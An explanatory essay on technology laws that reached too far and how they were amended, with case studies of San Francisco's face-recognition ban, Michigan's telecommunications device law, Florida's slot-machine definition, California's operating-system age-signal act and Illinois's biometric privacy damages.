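# Technology laws that covered too much, and how they were amended

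## What makes a technology law reach too far

Many laws regulate a technology by defining a kind of device, program or technical process and attaching a ban or a duty to whatever fits the definition. Such definitions also cover things that no legislator had in mind, so governments have repeatedly had to amend these laws, including encryption controls, drone laws, bans on face recognition and early AI statutes.

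San Francisco is a small example. In May 2019 it became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. City employees then reviewed the technology they already had. *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (Techdirt, 2019), drawing on a Wired report, recounts that the ban had made city-issued iPhones with face unlocking illegal, even with the feature switched off. The city amended the ban seven months after passing it.

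### The parts of a scope rule

A law's reach depends on six things: the thing it covers, the act it forbids or requires, the person it binds, the purpose, the exemptions and the penalty. A drafter can make a mistake in any of them, and mistakes in several made the phones illegal.

In *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors defined face recognition as an automated process that assists in "identifying or verifying" a person by the face. This definition included phones that check their owner's face. The ordinance forbade city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, so a department broke the ban by keeping such a phone, even with the feature turned off. The ban did not cover residents' own phones. The supervisors stated a purpose in the opening findings, protection from continuous government monitoring, but did not make it a condition of the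 ban. They also wrote a long list of exemptions that included telephones and office computers, but these exemptions applied only to "surveillance technology", a separate category that departments could use with the board's approval, and not to the face recognition ban.

The penalty determines how much harm a mistake elsewhere in the law does. San Francisco's penalty was mild, as an affected person could ask a court to order the city to comply. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021), a general account of how law meets new technology, gives the harsher example of the 1976 copyright statute. Congress set its penalties with established companies and deliberate pirates in mind. Personal computers then turned ordinary consumers into copiers, who faced the same complicated rules and damages of up to $150,000.

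Crootof and Ard sort the sources of trouble into artifacts, activities and actors, which suggests three ways to define a law's scope. Technology-based scope depends on what a thing is, contains or can do. Use-based scope depends on what someone does with it or why. Entity-based scope depends on who the regulated person or company is. Most statutes mix the three, and each type of scope fails in its own way. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered particular copying equipment, and because its drafters did not expect people to play music on computers, MP3 players fell outside it within six years. American federal gun law regulates mainly the sale and transfer of firearms, so it does not cover a person who prints a gun at home. American privacy laws bind libraries, bookstores and banks, but not the data brokers who gather much the same information from people's browsing.

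### Two kinds of error

The vocabulary for these failures comes largely from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Schauer describes a rule as a generalization that serves an underlying justification. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not cause the harm it was meant to prevent, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. For example, a restaurant might forbid dogs because they tend to annoy diners. That rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a sleeping guide dog that annoys nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in a shouting drunk.

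Schauer argues that people keep applying a rule even where it fails to serve its justification, whereas in conversation they drop or qualify a generalization when someone gives a counterexample. If people checked a rule's justification in every case, they would be judging case by case and the rule would have no effect. Some over-inclusion is therefore unavoidable with rules, and the useful question about a given law is how much it has and what harm that does.

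Both errors can sit in one rule. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 products, of which 50 cause the harm, while another 10 harmful products fall outside it. It over-covers 950 products and misses 10 of 60. Now suppose the rule turns on some measurable feature, say a product's power, and the legislature moves the line up or down. The numbers for the two moves are invented, but their pattern is typical:

| Position of the line | Products covered | Harmless products covered | Harmful products missed |
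|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 300 | 265 | 25 |
| Original | 1,000 | 950 | 10 |
| Wider | 1,600 | 1,542 | 2 |

Widening the rule catches 8 more harmful products but burdens 592 more harmless ones, or 74 for each harmful product caught. Narrowing it frees 685 harmless products but misses 15 more harmful ones, or about 46 freed for each one missed. A legislature should widen the rule if it would burden 74 harmless products to catch one harmful one, and narrow it if it would not burden even 46. If its limit is between 46 and 74, the original rule is the best of the three.

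The trade-off arises because power is only a measurable proxy for harm, and harmless products can be powerful too. Moving the threshold reduces one error, covering harmless products or missing harmful ones, but increases the other. Reducing both takes a better proxy or an additional condition, and either one has drawbacks. San Francisco could allow city phones without giving up anything it cared about, because its original line was badly drawn. But departments must now make written findings before they buy such a device and certify their compliance every year. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, an article on why law struggles with technological change, describes this as a trade-off between clarity and targeting, in which rules that track their goals more closely tend to be harder to read and apply.

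A broad rule is not always a bad one. Crootof and Ard note that bans are often broad on purpose. For example, the international ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury discourages states from investing in any weapon that might fall under it.

Bennett Moses points out that later inventions can make a law poorly targeted. Her usual example is the rule "no vehicles in the park". Someone may later invent a silent car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, which the rule would needlessly exclude, or a noisy one that hovers above the park, which the rule might miss. She holds that poor targeting at the time of enactment is usually deliberate, accepted for the sake of clarity, speed or compromise, whereas later inventions upset a balance that the lawmakers had struck. San Francisco's case fits neither description, because city employees already had the phones when the supervisors voted,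 and nobody had chosen to ban them.

### The argument over neutral drafting

A popular remedy is to write laws that don't name a specific technology. American copyright law restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed", so a new copying machine doesn't require a new statute. Lawyers call this technology-neutral drafting, though Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that its advocates use the term in several different senses. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, had already distinguished four aims, which Crootof and Ard summarise as achieving a particular effect, treating online and offline conduct alike, not favouring one technology over another with similar effects, and writing law that lasts. The best case for neutrality combines the last two aims, because a rule about effects applies the same test to every product,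 present or future, and leaves makers free to find better ways to meet it. The main danger, for which Crootof and Ard also cite Koops, is that a neutral law can become too vague to mean anything.

Bennett Moses uses rules about car brakes to show how a law can become too broad. Requiring anti-lock brakes favours one device, while requiring a car to stop within a set distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes alike but is unfair to a future car that stops slowly and harms nobody it hits. More general rules allow for more inventions, but a rule as general as "all must act so as to preserve human life" is no use to a manufacturer. She advises drafting for the most general goal at which the law still works in practice, and leaving the details to an agency that can revise them faster than a legislature can. Her advice relied partly on the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred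 to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. That change has less effect on agencies whose statutes expressly let them write rules.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm argued for technology-specific laws in a 2010 article, *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*. As Crootof and Ard report his argument, a law that names a technology in effect expires when people stop using that technology. A wiretapping law that covers only telephones will not govern the internet, so legislators have to reconsider the rules when people change medium, and they don't have to guess an arbitrary expiry date in advance. Since legislators usually act on poor information, a short-lived rule can do less damage.

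This argument is good for technologies that disappear but much weaker for technologies that spread. Face recognition stayed in use after 2019, and as manufacturers built it into ordinary phones, a law that named it covered more objects. A law can also stay on the books after the technology it covers has changed beyond recognition. Crootof and Ard point to a New York statute that still requires a seat for the operator in passenger elevators that an operator runs for the public.

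Crootof and Ard place rules on a spectrum, from a ban on one model of rifle in a park, through bans on guns and on weapons, to a ban on any activity that might hurt others. They don't favour either end, but ask who will settle the doubtful cases. Specific rules keep that power with the legislature but tend to leave gaps, while neutral rules give it to regulators, prosecutors and judges but tend to cover too much. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-review article, takes the most sceptical view. It argues that special statutes for new technologies turn out "bespoke but brittle" and that the general tools of the common law work better. That seems right where an injured person can sue afterwards, but less so for San Francisco's concern about government facial recognition, since people seldom learn that a camera has recognised them.

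Precision is separate from neutrality, although writers often confuse the two. A ban on noise above 50 decibels after 10 p.m. is precise and names no technology, while a town ordinance that tells users of leaf blowers to be courteous is vague and names one. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow explained that a precise rule costs more to write than a vague standard, because its drafters must work out the answers in advance, but less to apply, because judges and people who want to obey it don't have to work them out afresh. If precision adds $1 million to the cost of drafting and saves $1,000 on each decision, it pays for itself after 1,000 decisions. A precise technology law needs more decisions to recover its cost, because the drafting cost recurs whenever the products change.

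### Mistakes and lost fights

An amendment that narrows a law may correct an error or reflect a political defeat. It corrects an error when it removes unintended coverage, which the law's drafters say they did not want. It reflects a political defeat when it removes contested coverage, which the drafters wanted and others opposed.

San Francisco's ban on face recognition covered phones unintentionally. The better evidence for this is the December amendment that fixed the problem. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, the ban's main author, sponsored it, all eleven supervisors voted for it, and it kept the ban on using face recognition. Peskin's earlier statement about the law's intent is weaker evidence. According to *Police in San Francisco banned from using facial recognition technology*, in the trade magazine *Police Professional*, he said that the law was not meant to stop any technology the city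 already used, but he made an exception for face recognition, which the phones contained. The board did deliberately cover devices that monitor the work of city employees, since it removed an exemption for them before voting on the May ordinance.

Other amendments reflect a political defeat rather than a drafting error. Crootof and Ard recount that in 2013, after intensive lobbying, California gave Uber, Lyft and similar companies lighter rules than taxis, defeating people who thought taxi rules should bind those companies. Both sides have reason to blur the difference. Opponents of a law find it easier to ask for a "fix" than for a retreat, and sponsors who have retreated may prefer to say they never meant the law to reach that far. What sponsors said before the complaint is therefore better evidence of what they intended than what they said after it.

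### Kinds of repair

A legislature can amend the text of a law, sometimes very late. An 1872 California statute treated a husband as the father of any child his wife had while living with him, unless he was impotent. Bennett Moses notes that parties began to use blood tests in paternity suits in the 1930s, but the legislature did not let them rebut this presumption until 1980. An exemption is quicker. It takes named things, people or uses out of the law but leaves the definition alone, so the next unforeseen product may need another exemption. In *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), San Francisco's supervisors exempted face recognition that comes built into a product, on conditions that include leaving that feature unused.

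The same ordinance lets the City Administrator issue official guidance after notice and a public hearing. The guidance may not contradict the ordinance, and it lapses once someone introduces an ordinance to replace it. Some legislatures go further and give an agency updating power, which lets it change a definition or number without a new statute.

Courts can also narrow a rule, most freely when judges created it. The common-law maxim that a landowner owns the air "up to the heavens" would have made flying over someone's land a trespass, and in 1923 a Minnesota court dismissed it as the product of a primitive industrial age. Judges have less room to narrow a statute, and very little when its wording is as plain as "retain".

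Officials may also not enforce the law. This takes no effort, but Crootof and Ard explain that it is a poor solution because officials can still enforce the rule selectively or discriminatorily, and people who see it ignored lose respect for other laws. Repeal removes these risks, but legislatures have little reason to spend time on a law that no one enforces. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi once proposed that courts should remove such laws instead. Bennett Moses thought the problem too small to justify giving judges that power.

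### Why the failure rate is unknown

Only the cases that went wrong in public can be studied. Crootof and Ard observe that most existing law applies to most new technologies most of the time, and that headline cases hide this. Thirty known failures could come from forty technology laws or from four thousand, so a collection of failures cannot show how often such laws fail. Public cases also leave out some failures, because a person who gives up a harmless activity that a badly drawn law forbids leaves no record. San Francisco found its illegal phones only because employees went through what the city owned. Public cases can still show how a definition came to cover the wrong thing, who complained, and whether the amendment still worked when the next product arrived.

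## Definitions that fit ordinary phones and computers

Drafters often define a product by what it does. A cable descrambler decrypts signals, for example, and a slot machine runs a game whose result the player cannot predict. This works only when no other product fits the definition. Phones and computers can fit it too, because they run whatever programs their owners install and so can decrypt signals, host games of chance and recognise faces. Critics have objected that laws in Michigan, Florida, San Francisco and California covered phones or computers for this reason. They were right about some of these laws and exaggerated the problem in others.

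### Michigan's ban on hiding where a signal comes from

In 2002 the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade body, asked Michigan legislators for help against piracy. *Increase Various Criminal Fines/Revise Telecom Penalties* (2003), written by Michigan House staff, describes people filming in cinemas with digital camcorders, and using descramblers, smart cards and cable modems to watch cable television without authorisation. The anti-piracy text was added to House Bill 6079, which had started in May as a plan to raise old fines, including the fine for needlessly docking a horse's tail. According to the voting record *2002 House Bill 6079 / Public Act 672* (2002), the Senate added the text on 11 December and passed the bill 34 to 0 the same day. The House agreed the next day, 98 to 1, and the act took effect on 31 March 2003.

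Michigan's *HB 6079* (2002) defined a "telecommunications access device" to include "any type of instrument, device, machine, equipment, technology, or software" that facilitates telecommunications. Every phone, modem and web browser fits that description. The bill made it a felony to make or possess a device while intending it to be used to avoid paying for a service, to conceal "the existence or place of origin or destination" of a service, or to do things such as receive, decrypt or retransmit a service without the provider's consent. An offender faced up to four years in prison, a $2,000 fine or both, and each device counted as a separate violation.

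Critics learned of the Michigan act through similar bills in other states. In late March 2003 Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote about the Massachusetts and Texas bills in *Use a Firewall, Go to Jail*, on his blog Freedom to Tinker. His main example was network address translation, which lets several computers share one internet address. A home router replaces the sender's address on each outgoing packet of data with its own, then directs each reply to the right computer. The internet provider sees only the router's address, so the router conceals where each packet came from. Most firewalls also used address translation, and every version of Windows from the previous five years supported it. A reader, Larry Blunk, then told Felten that Michigan had already enacted its own version of the bills.

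Niels Provos, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, acted on this reading. He moved his papers and software abroad and barred US residents from them (OODA Loop, 2003). Provos studied steganography, which hides messages inside other data, and honeypots, decoy machines that detect hackers. He said his dissertation was about concealing the existence of communication.

The critics were right about the definition of a device but only partly right about firewalls. The bills that Felten quoted banned concealing the origin of a "communication" from the provider. Michigan's clause concerned the origin of a "telecommunications service", defined as a service lawfully provided for a charge. A router hides which computer sent a packet, but it hardly hides where the internet service comes from. The clause on retransmission was more dangerous to ordinary people, since a wireless router retransmits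 an internet connection around the house, and subscribers seldom ask their provider's permission. *A Brief Analysis of the "Super DMCA"* (2003), by the consumer group Public Knowledge, gave this example. It attacked the model bill that MPAA lobbyists had been promoting and counted six states that had passed a version. Opponents took the nickname "Super DMCA" from the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks.

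The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 981* (1996) already contained the concealment clause, next to a list of devices that named computers, telephones and modems. The broad wording had therefore been in force since 1997, but the outcry began only when bills in other states prompted people to read the law.

James Koetje, the representative who had sponsored the 2002 act, also sponsored the bill to amend it. House staff wrote in the Michigan Legislature's *Telecommunications* (2003) that he had reportedly been "inundated with calls and letters". They listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, among the critics, but called it the "Electronic Freedom Foundation". The House passed the bill 104 to 0. The governor signed it, as the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4802* (2004), on 12 February 2004, and it took effect that day.

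| Part of the offence | From 31 March 2003 | From 12 February 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intending the device for a listed act, or having reason to know that someone else does | Intent to defraud by doing a listed act |
| Concealing a service's origin or destination | Listed | Still listed |
| Receiving, decrypting or retransmitting without the provider's authority | Listed, along with helping others do so | Listed, without the words on helping others |
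| Distributing plans and instructions | Covers unlawful devices, and ordinary devices likely to serve a listed act | Covers unlawful devices only |
| Definition of a device | Anything that facilitates telecommunications | The same |

Before the amendment, an intent to conceal met the offence's state-of-mind requirement. Afterwards a prosecutor had to prove an intent to defraud, which a person who installs a firewall against hackers does not have. The amendment also replaced "unlawful" devices with "any type" of device in the main offence, so the offence covered every device and relied on the owner's purpose to separate the guilty from the innocent. The House staff understated this when they wrote that the bill would make no substantive change and would merely clarify the law. The voting record *2003 House Bill 4802 / 2004 Public Act 1* (2003) summarised the bill as a broadening because of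 the new device wording, which left out the effect of the intent requirement.

The critics had disagreed beforehand about whether such a change would be enough. Felten objected on Freedom to Tinker that intent to conceal was a much lower bar than intent to defraud, and said that a fraud requirement would not trouble him. Public Knowledge warned that a court might treat a mere breach of a service contract as fraud. For most people, Felten's view was the better one. A subscriber who hides a second computer behind a router to escape a per-computer fee might be in trouble, but that is close to the cable theft the law was meant to stop.

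The amendment left one gap. A person can still break the ban on distributing instructions for an unlawful device without intending to defraud anyone, and unlawful devices include any that someone has programmed to be capable of intercepting a service without the provider's consent. On a plain reading, a security researcher who publishes directions for building an interception tool could still break the law. The Michigan Legislature's *Obtaining telecommunications services with intent to avoid charge*, as it stood in August 2025, keeps the 2002 definition, and its *Prohibited conduct with regard to telecommunications access device* keeps the offence as amended in 2004. The legislature made no further amendment as smartphones and commercial privacy software spread.

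### Florida's slot machines

Florida has generally banned slot machines since 1937. The old definition covered any device that a person worked by inserting "money, coin, or other object" and that might then, through chance, pay out something of value or give extra plays. In the 2000s, shops known as internet cafés began offering "sweepstakes" that looked like spinning reels. A customer bought internet time, used an account number to play at a terminal, and collected any winnings at the counter. A central computer assigned the results, so the promoters argued that the terminal contained no element of chance and could not be a slot machine. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2013) records 595 state filings for electronic sweepstakes in the 2006–07 fiscal year and 2,019 in the next.

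The legislature responded by passing HB 155, which the governor approved on 10 April 2013. The bill extended the definition to any "system or network of devices", which addressed the argument about the central computer. It let an account number or code count as a way of starting the machine, which addressed the missing coin. It covered winning by skill as well as by chance. Each addition made sense against the cafés, but together they removed the features that had limited the definition to something close to a coin-slot machine.

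About 1,000 internet cafés closed almost immediately, according to Techdirt's *Way To Go Florida* (2013). One owner, Incredible Investments, sued with the help of Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz. The company's lawyer, Justin Kaplan, said the legislators had "essentially criminalized everything". In Miami New Times' *Florida Might Have Accidentally Outlawed the Internet, Cell Phones*, Kaplan argues that almost any phone or computer with an internet connection can run a game of chance, including the computers the legislators used to draft the law.

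Kaplan's reading goes further than the text. A machine is a slot machine only if it is "adapted for use" so that the user may gain money, something else of value, or further chances to play. Since an unused phone offers its owner no prize, Kaplan's reading requires "adapted" to mean merely "able to be adapted". The reference to further chances is a more serious problem, because it covers a free phone game that rewards a good score with another turn, even though nobody pays or wins money.

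The same section of the law contains a presumption that makes the prosecutor's job easier. According to the copy published by the Syfert Injury Law Firm, a court presumes that a device is a prohibited slot machine if someone uses it to display images of games of chance, it is part of a scheme involving "any payment or donation of money", and the scheme awards something of value. Ordinary phone use rarely meets all three conditions, which defenders of the law could cite as a limit on its reach. But a device outside the presumption can still meet the definition, so the payment and prize conditions limit the law less than that defence suggests.

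| Device | Fits the 2013 definition | Triggers the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Café terminal with spinning reels and cash prizes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone whose owner bets money on a casino website | Arguably | Yes |
| Phone with a free game that gives extra turns | Yes, read literally | No |
| Phone without games | Only on Kaplan's reading of "adapted" | No |

Law360's *Incredible Investments, LLC v. Fernandez-Rundle* (2013) reports that federal judge Ursula Ungaro dismissed the first version of the café's complaint in November 2013 because the owner had not alleged a constitutional injury to its business. She therefore did not have to choose between these readings.

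Arcades had a stronger grievance than phone owners. Once the slot-machine definition covered games of skill, an arcade game that gave prizes was lawful only if it fitted a separate, older exemption. That exemption applied only to truck stops and to arcades with at least 50 games, and it capped prizes at 75 cents a game. It also referred to inserting a coin, wording that HB 155 kept even though Florida courts had disagreed over whether a game that took banknotes qualified. Two arcade operators in Broward County sued, arguing that the statute was too vague to enforce, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to suspend the statute while the case went on, in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

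The legislature fixed this part in 2015 with the Family Amusement Games Act. The act let players start a game with a card, banknote or token as well as a coin, which suited arcades that had switched to reloadable cards. It raised the prize limit to $5.25 a game and tied it to inflation. It also replaced a vague distinction between skill and chance with a list of features that make something a game of chance, such as a random number generator that decides the winner or a control that lets the operator stop a player from winning.

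The act did not change the definition of a slot machine, whose amendment history in the law firm's copy ends in 2013. The law firm Goodwin (2016) noted that Florida still prohibited skill-based slot machines that pay out cash or other things of value. The legislators wanted to prohibit those machines, just as they wanted to close the cafés. They showed no sign of wanting to cover a free phone game, but the definition still covers it.

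### San Francisco's phones and Brookline's exemption

San Francisco's 2019 ban forbade city departments to keep face recognition technology as well as to use it, so it covered city iPhones even when Face ID, Apple's face-unlocking feature, was switched off.

The December amendment kept the broad definition of face recognition but, on four conditions, let departments have products that include it. The face recognition must come built into a product that does other things. The department must not use that feature. Before buying the product, the department must find in writing that its other functions are critically necessary and that no reasonable alternative exists. It must also certify every year that it has complied.

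In December 2019 the finding about alternatives was more than a formality for an iPhone. Apple still sold the iPhone 8, which had a fingerprint reader and no Face ID, so a strict official could have asked why a department needed a newer model. As manufacturers drop such models, the finding becomes easier to make and the public learns less from it.

The board could have changed the definition instead. A phone that checks its owner's face compares it with one stored record, with the owner's cooperation, while the surveillance that worried the supervisors compares a stranger's face with many records. A ban that covered only the second kind, or that depended on consent, as Illinois's biometric privacy law does for companies, would have let city employees unlock their phones by face. The amendment still doesn't allow this, although it seems unlikely to harm anyone.

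The board had reason to be cautious, however. Wired reported that while employees were counting phones, police staff were hurrying to disable an unpublicized face-recognition system for searching mug shots. Under a flat ban on use, no one can argue that a definition permits such a system.

Brookline, a town next to Boston, passed its own ban in the same month and exempted personal devices from the start. This short exemption covers the phones officials carry without requiring anyone to write findings or certificates. However, because it depends on the kind of device, it does not cover an office photo program that sorts pictures by face or a security camera that comes with face matching installed. San Francisco's conditions can accommodate both.

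### California's operating systems

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, is meant to let apps know how old their users are. From January 2027, whoever provides a device's operating system must ask for the main user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. The system then sends apps and app stores a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The governor signed the bill in October 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

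In July 2025, the bill applied to "covered manufacturers" and required parental consent for some downloads, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025). Amendments in September removed the parental controls and limited the bill to operating system providers and app developers. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes this as a significant narrowing, and the amendments did narrow the bill's duties. But they also introduced the definition that caused the trouble, under which an operating system provider was anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a computer or phone.

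Apple and Microsoft each fit all three verbs and also run their users' accounts. Linux, by contrast, is a family of free operating systems that volunteers and companies assemble from thousands of separately written parts, under licences that let anyone copy and change them. A volunteer who writes part of the system "develops" it, and a hobbyist who runs a modified copy at home arguably "controls" it. Neither has to be a business or know who the users are. If a project added an age question, anyone could lawfully remove it and share the changed version.

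The state may seek up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. A volunteer project with 1,000 children among its Californian users could face up to $2.5 million for a single negligent violation.

Linux sites and computer magazines took up the issue early in 2026, and EFF (2026) listed their coverage in an opposition letter that May. By then the act's author, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, was already amending it. She had introduced AB 1856 in February, after Linux developers and EFF raised concerns, according to CyberInsider (2026). The bill gained an exemption for open-source systems and a proposal to make web browsers and websites request users' ages, and EFF kept opposing it. After lawmakers dropped that proposal, EFF withdrew its opposition to the bill but maintained that AB 1043 itself threatened anonymity and privacy. Covering volunteers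 looks like a mistake, since Wicks corrected it and kept the rest of her scheme. EFF failed to get the age signals removed because Wicks still wanted them.

Both chambers passed AB 1856 in late August with no votes against it. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026, and it became chapter 184 of that year's statutes, according to the copy of the official text on the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (*AB 1856*, 2026). The original act was due to take effect almost four months later.

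The amendment excludes from the definition of an operating system provider anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify the software. As CyberInsider notes, the text names neither Linux nor any particular licence, so a new free system would qualify for the exclusion without another amendment. The amendment also limits the duty to ask for an age to operating systems with an account setup feature, which exempts many simple devices.

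The main open question is how the amendment applies to commercial products built on open-source systems. Google publishes the core of Android under an open licence, but most Android phones come with closed Google software. The buyer of such a phone is not allowed to modify and redistribute the whole package, which suggests that the phone's operating system stays covered. The amendment does not settle whether the licence test applies to the open core or the finished product. The same doubt applies to Valve's handheld game console, which runs a Linux system and Valve's closed app store. A company that sells laptops with an entirely open system seems to be exempt, because the exemption depends on the licence and not on whether anyone makes money.

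The wording also exempts a person who distributes an application on open terms, rather than the product. Microsoft distributes some applications, including Windows Terminal, under open licences, so a literal reading would free it from the duty for Windows as well. A court would probably reject that result as absurd, but the legislature could have prevented it by exempting "that operating system".

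The exemption removes volunteers from the definition of an operating system provider, but not from the definitions of an app store or a developer. Many Linux projects run a public library of programs by outside authors, which resembles the act's description of an app store. A store must request an age signal from the user's operating system provider, but an exempt system may have no such provider. The act excludes software components that nobody offers as stand-alone applications through a store, so it doesn't cover some of the programs in these libraries, but this exclusion doesn't apply to complete applications.

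### Which repairs changed the rule

Koetje, Peskin and Wicks each amended a law they had written or sponsored. They did so within a year of the law taking effect in Michigan and San Francisco, and before it took effect in California. All three amendments kept the main ban or duty and passed unanimously or nearly so. It helped that the complaint concerned something ordinary, such as a firewall or a phone, and that critics could explain it in a sentence. The complaint about phones in Florida was just as ordinary and easy to explain, but it led to no amendment. The claim that the state had banned phones was too strong, and phone owners, unlike the arcades, had no business to lose.

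Only California rewrote the definition that had caused the trouble. It used the software licence as a new proxy, which led to the doubts about Android. Michigan kept its broad definition but made it matter less by requiring intent to defraud, which an innocent owner of any device lacks, even if the device was invented after 2004. San Francisco's amendment also works for new products, but it requires paperwork for each purchase and still bans harmless uses. Florida's 2015 act dealt only with arcade games, and Brookline's exemption only with personal devices.

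Michigan's approach has its own drawback. Proving what someone intended is harder than proving what they possessed, and the 2004 amendment also deleted the language covering people who had reason to know that others intended to misuse a device. A shop that sells altered cable boxes and asks no questions is now harder to convict. The tradeoff made sense for firewalls and routers, because harmless owners far outnumber thieves. It would make less sense for a device that can do serious damage when its owner is merely careless.

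## Damages counted per scan in the Illinois biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers a short list of bodily measurements, and the legislature has never changed that list. Legislators finally acted because of complaints about damages. How hard people work to avoid breaking a law depends on the penalty. An employer that owes nothing for a forgotten consent form may never notice the law. If the employer instead owes $1,000 each time a worker uses the time clock, a firm with 50 workers who clock in and out owes $100,000 by the first evening. Penalties that large widen the law's reach without any change to its wording, because companies stop offering harmless things that the law allows and lawyers sue over lapses that hurt nobody.

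### What the act requires

The Illinois General Assembly wrote the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) mainly with shopping in mind. Its opening findings mention finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and state that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. Pay By Touch, a company that ran finger-scan payments, had just gone bankrupt, and its customers did not know what would happen to their records.

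The act defines a biometric identifier as a scan of the retina or iris, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of the geometry of a hand or face. It excludes photographs, signatures, physical descriptions and much medical data. The act also covers biometric information, meaning any information based on such an identifier and used to identify a person. It applies to individuals and private organisations but exempts government agencies, contractors while working for them, and financial institutions covered by federal privacy law. The purpose of the collection hardly matters, so a bakery with a biometric time clock has the same duties as a company whose business depends on face scans.

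Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last dealings with the person. It may not sell the data, and it needs consent or a reason listed in the law to share it. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation may sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for the actual loss if that is higher, plus lawyers' fees.

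The drafters also had employers in mind, because the definition of a written release lets an employer make signing one a condition of the job. They intended the law to cover time clocks, and an employer could comply by having each worker sign one form.

### Time clocks, photo albums and virtual glasses

Employers bought fingerprint and hand-scanning clocks to stop workers from clocking in for absent colleagues, and many never collected the releases the act requires. Most of these cases raised little doubt about whether the scans met the act's definition, but photo tagging raised more because the act excludes photographs. Tagging software finds a face in a picture, turns its features into a list of numbers, and compares that list with others to group pictures of the same person.

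In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), Google argued that the act's exclusion of photographs also covers faceprints made from them. A federal judge in Chicago disagreed, reading "identifier" to mean a set of measurements, whatever medium a company takes them from. The judge noted that the exclusion of data "derived from" photographs appears only in the definition of biometric information. On this reading, the act covers the measurements but not the photograph. That seems right, since the opposite reading would exempt most face recognition, which starts from a camera image. But Enzuzo, a company that blogs about privacy compliance, notes that nobody has resolved the tension in the statute's text. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over its tagging feature rather than have a jury decide.

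A suit against Apple is now testing whether the act covers face data kept on a user's device. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that on 30 September Judge Nancy Rosenstengel threw out the claims based on cropped pictures of faces. She left for trial whether Apple's numerical faceprints are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls those that stay on a user's device. She held that Apple controls the encrypted faceprints it copies to its own servers, since it can lock, move or delete them even if it cannot read them. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that a month earlier the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung. The phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung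 had their data. A feature that keeps all its data on the phone thus has a better chance of falling outside the act, which regulates data that companies hold.

Shoppers have also sued online sellers that let them try on glasses through a webcam. The software locates the eyes and nose to place the frames, and the shoppers argued that this is a scan of face geometry. Sellers responded with the act's health-care exemption. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*, a law firm's account, describes how one seller, Gunnar Optiks, tried to use both parts of it. In 2024 an Illinois appellate court held that an online shop is not a health care setting. Gunnar then argued in a federal suit that it had collected the data for health care treatment, and a judge dismissed the case. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that the Seventh Circuit revived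 the case on 10 July 2026, finding that the judge needed more evidence. The exemption depends on the product sold, which has little to do with the risk to the shopper. A shop that lets customers try on lipstick cannot use the exemption, though its software measures faces in much the same way.

### Suing without further injury

In 2014 a Six Flags amusement park near Chicago took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass while he was on a school trip. His mother sued without alleging that anyone had stolen or misused the print. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that a company that violates a person's rights under the act "aggrieves" that person, who can sue without showing any further harm. The court reasoned that private suits are the act's only means of enforcement, and that compliance costs a business little compared with an irreversible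 injury.

The act covers too much if the harm it addresses is identity theft, since most time-clock cases involve none, but not if the harm is losing control over one's own fingerprint, which every scan without consent causes. The court took the second view. Either way, *Rosenbach* let people sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself, a requirement that would have kept most of these cases out of court.

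### Counting every scan

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant and scanned her finger to open her pay stubs and the restaurant's computers. White Castle had used such a system since about 2004 but did not ask for consent until 2018. When she sued, the company argued she was too late because any violation had happened at her first scan after the act took effect in 2008. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three, holding in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan is a new collection and every transmission to an outside firm is a new disclosure.

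The dispute was about the deadline for suing, but counting each scan as a violation also multiplied the damages, because the act sets them "for each violation". White Castle estimated that claims by as many as 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, which is about $1.8 million an employee, or some 358 scans each at $5,000 a scan. The company warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

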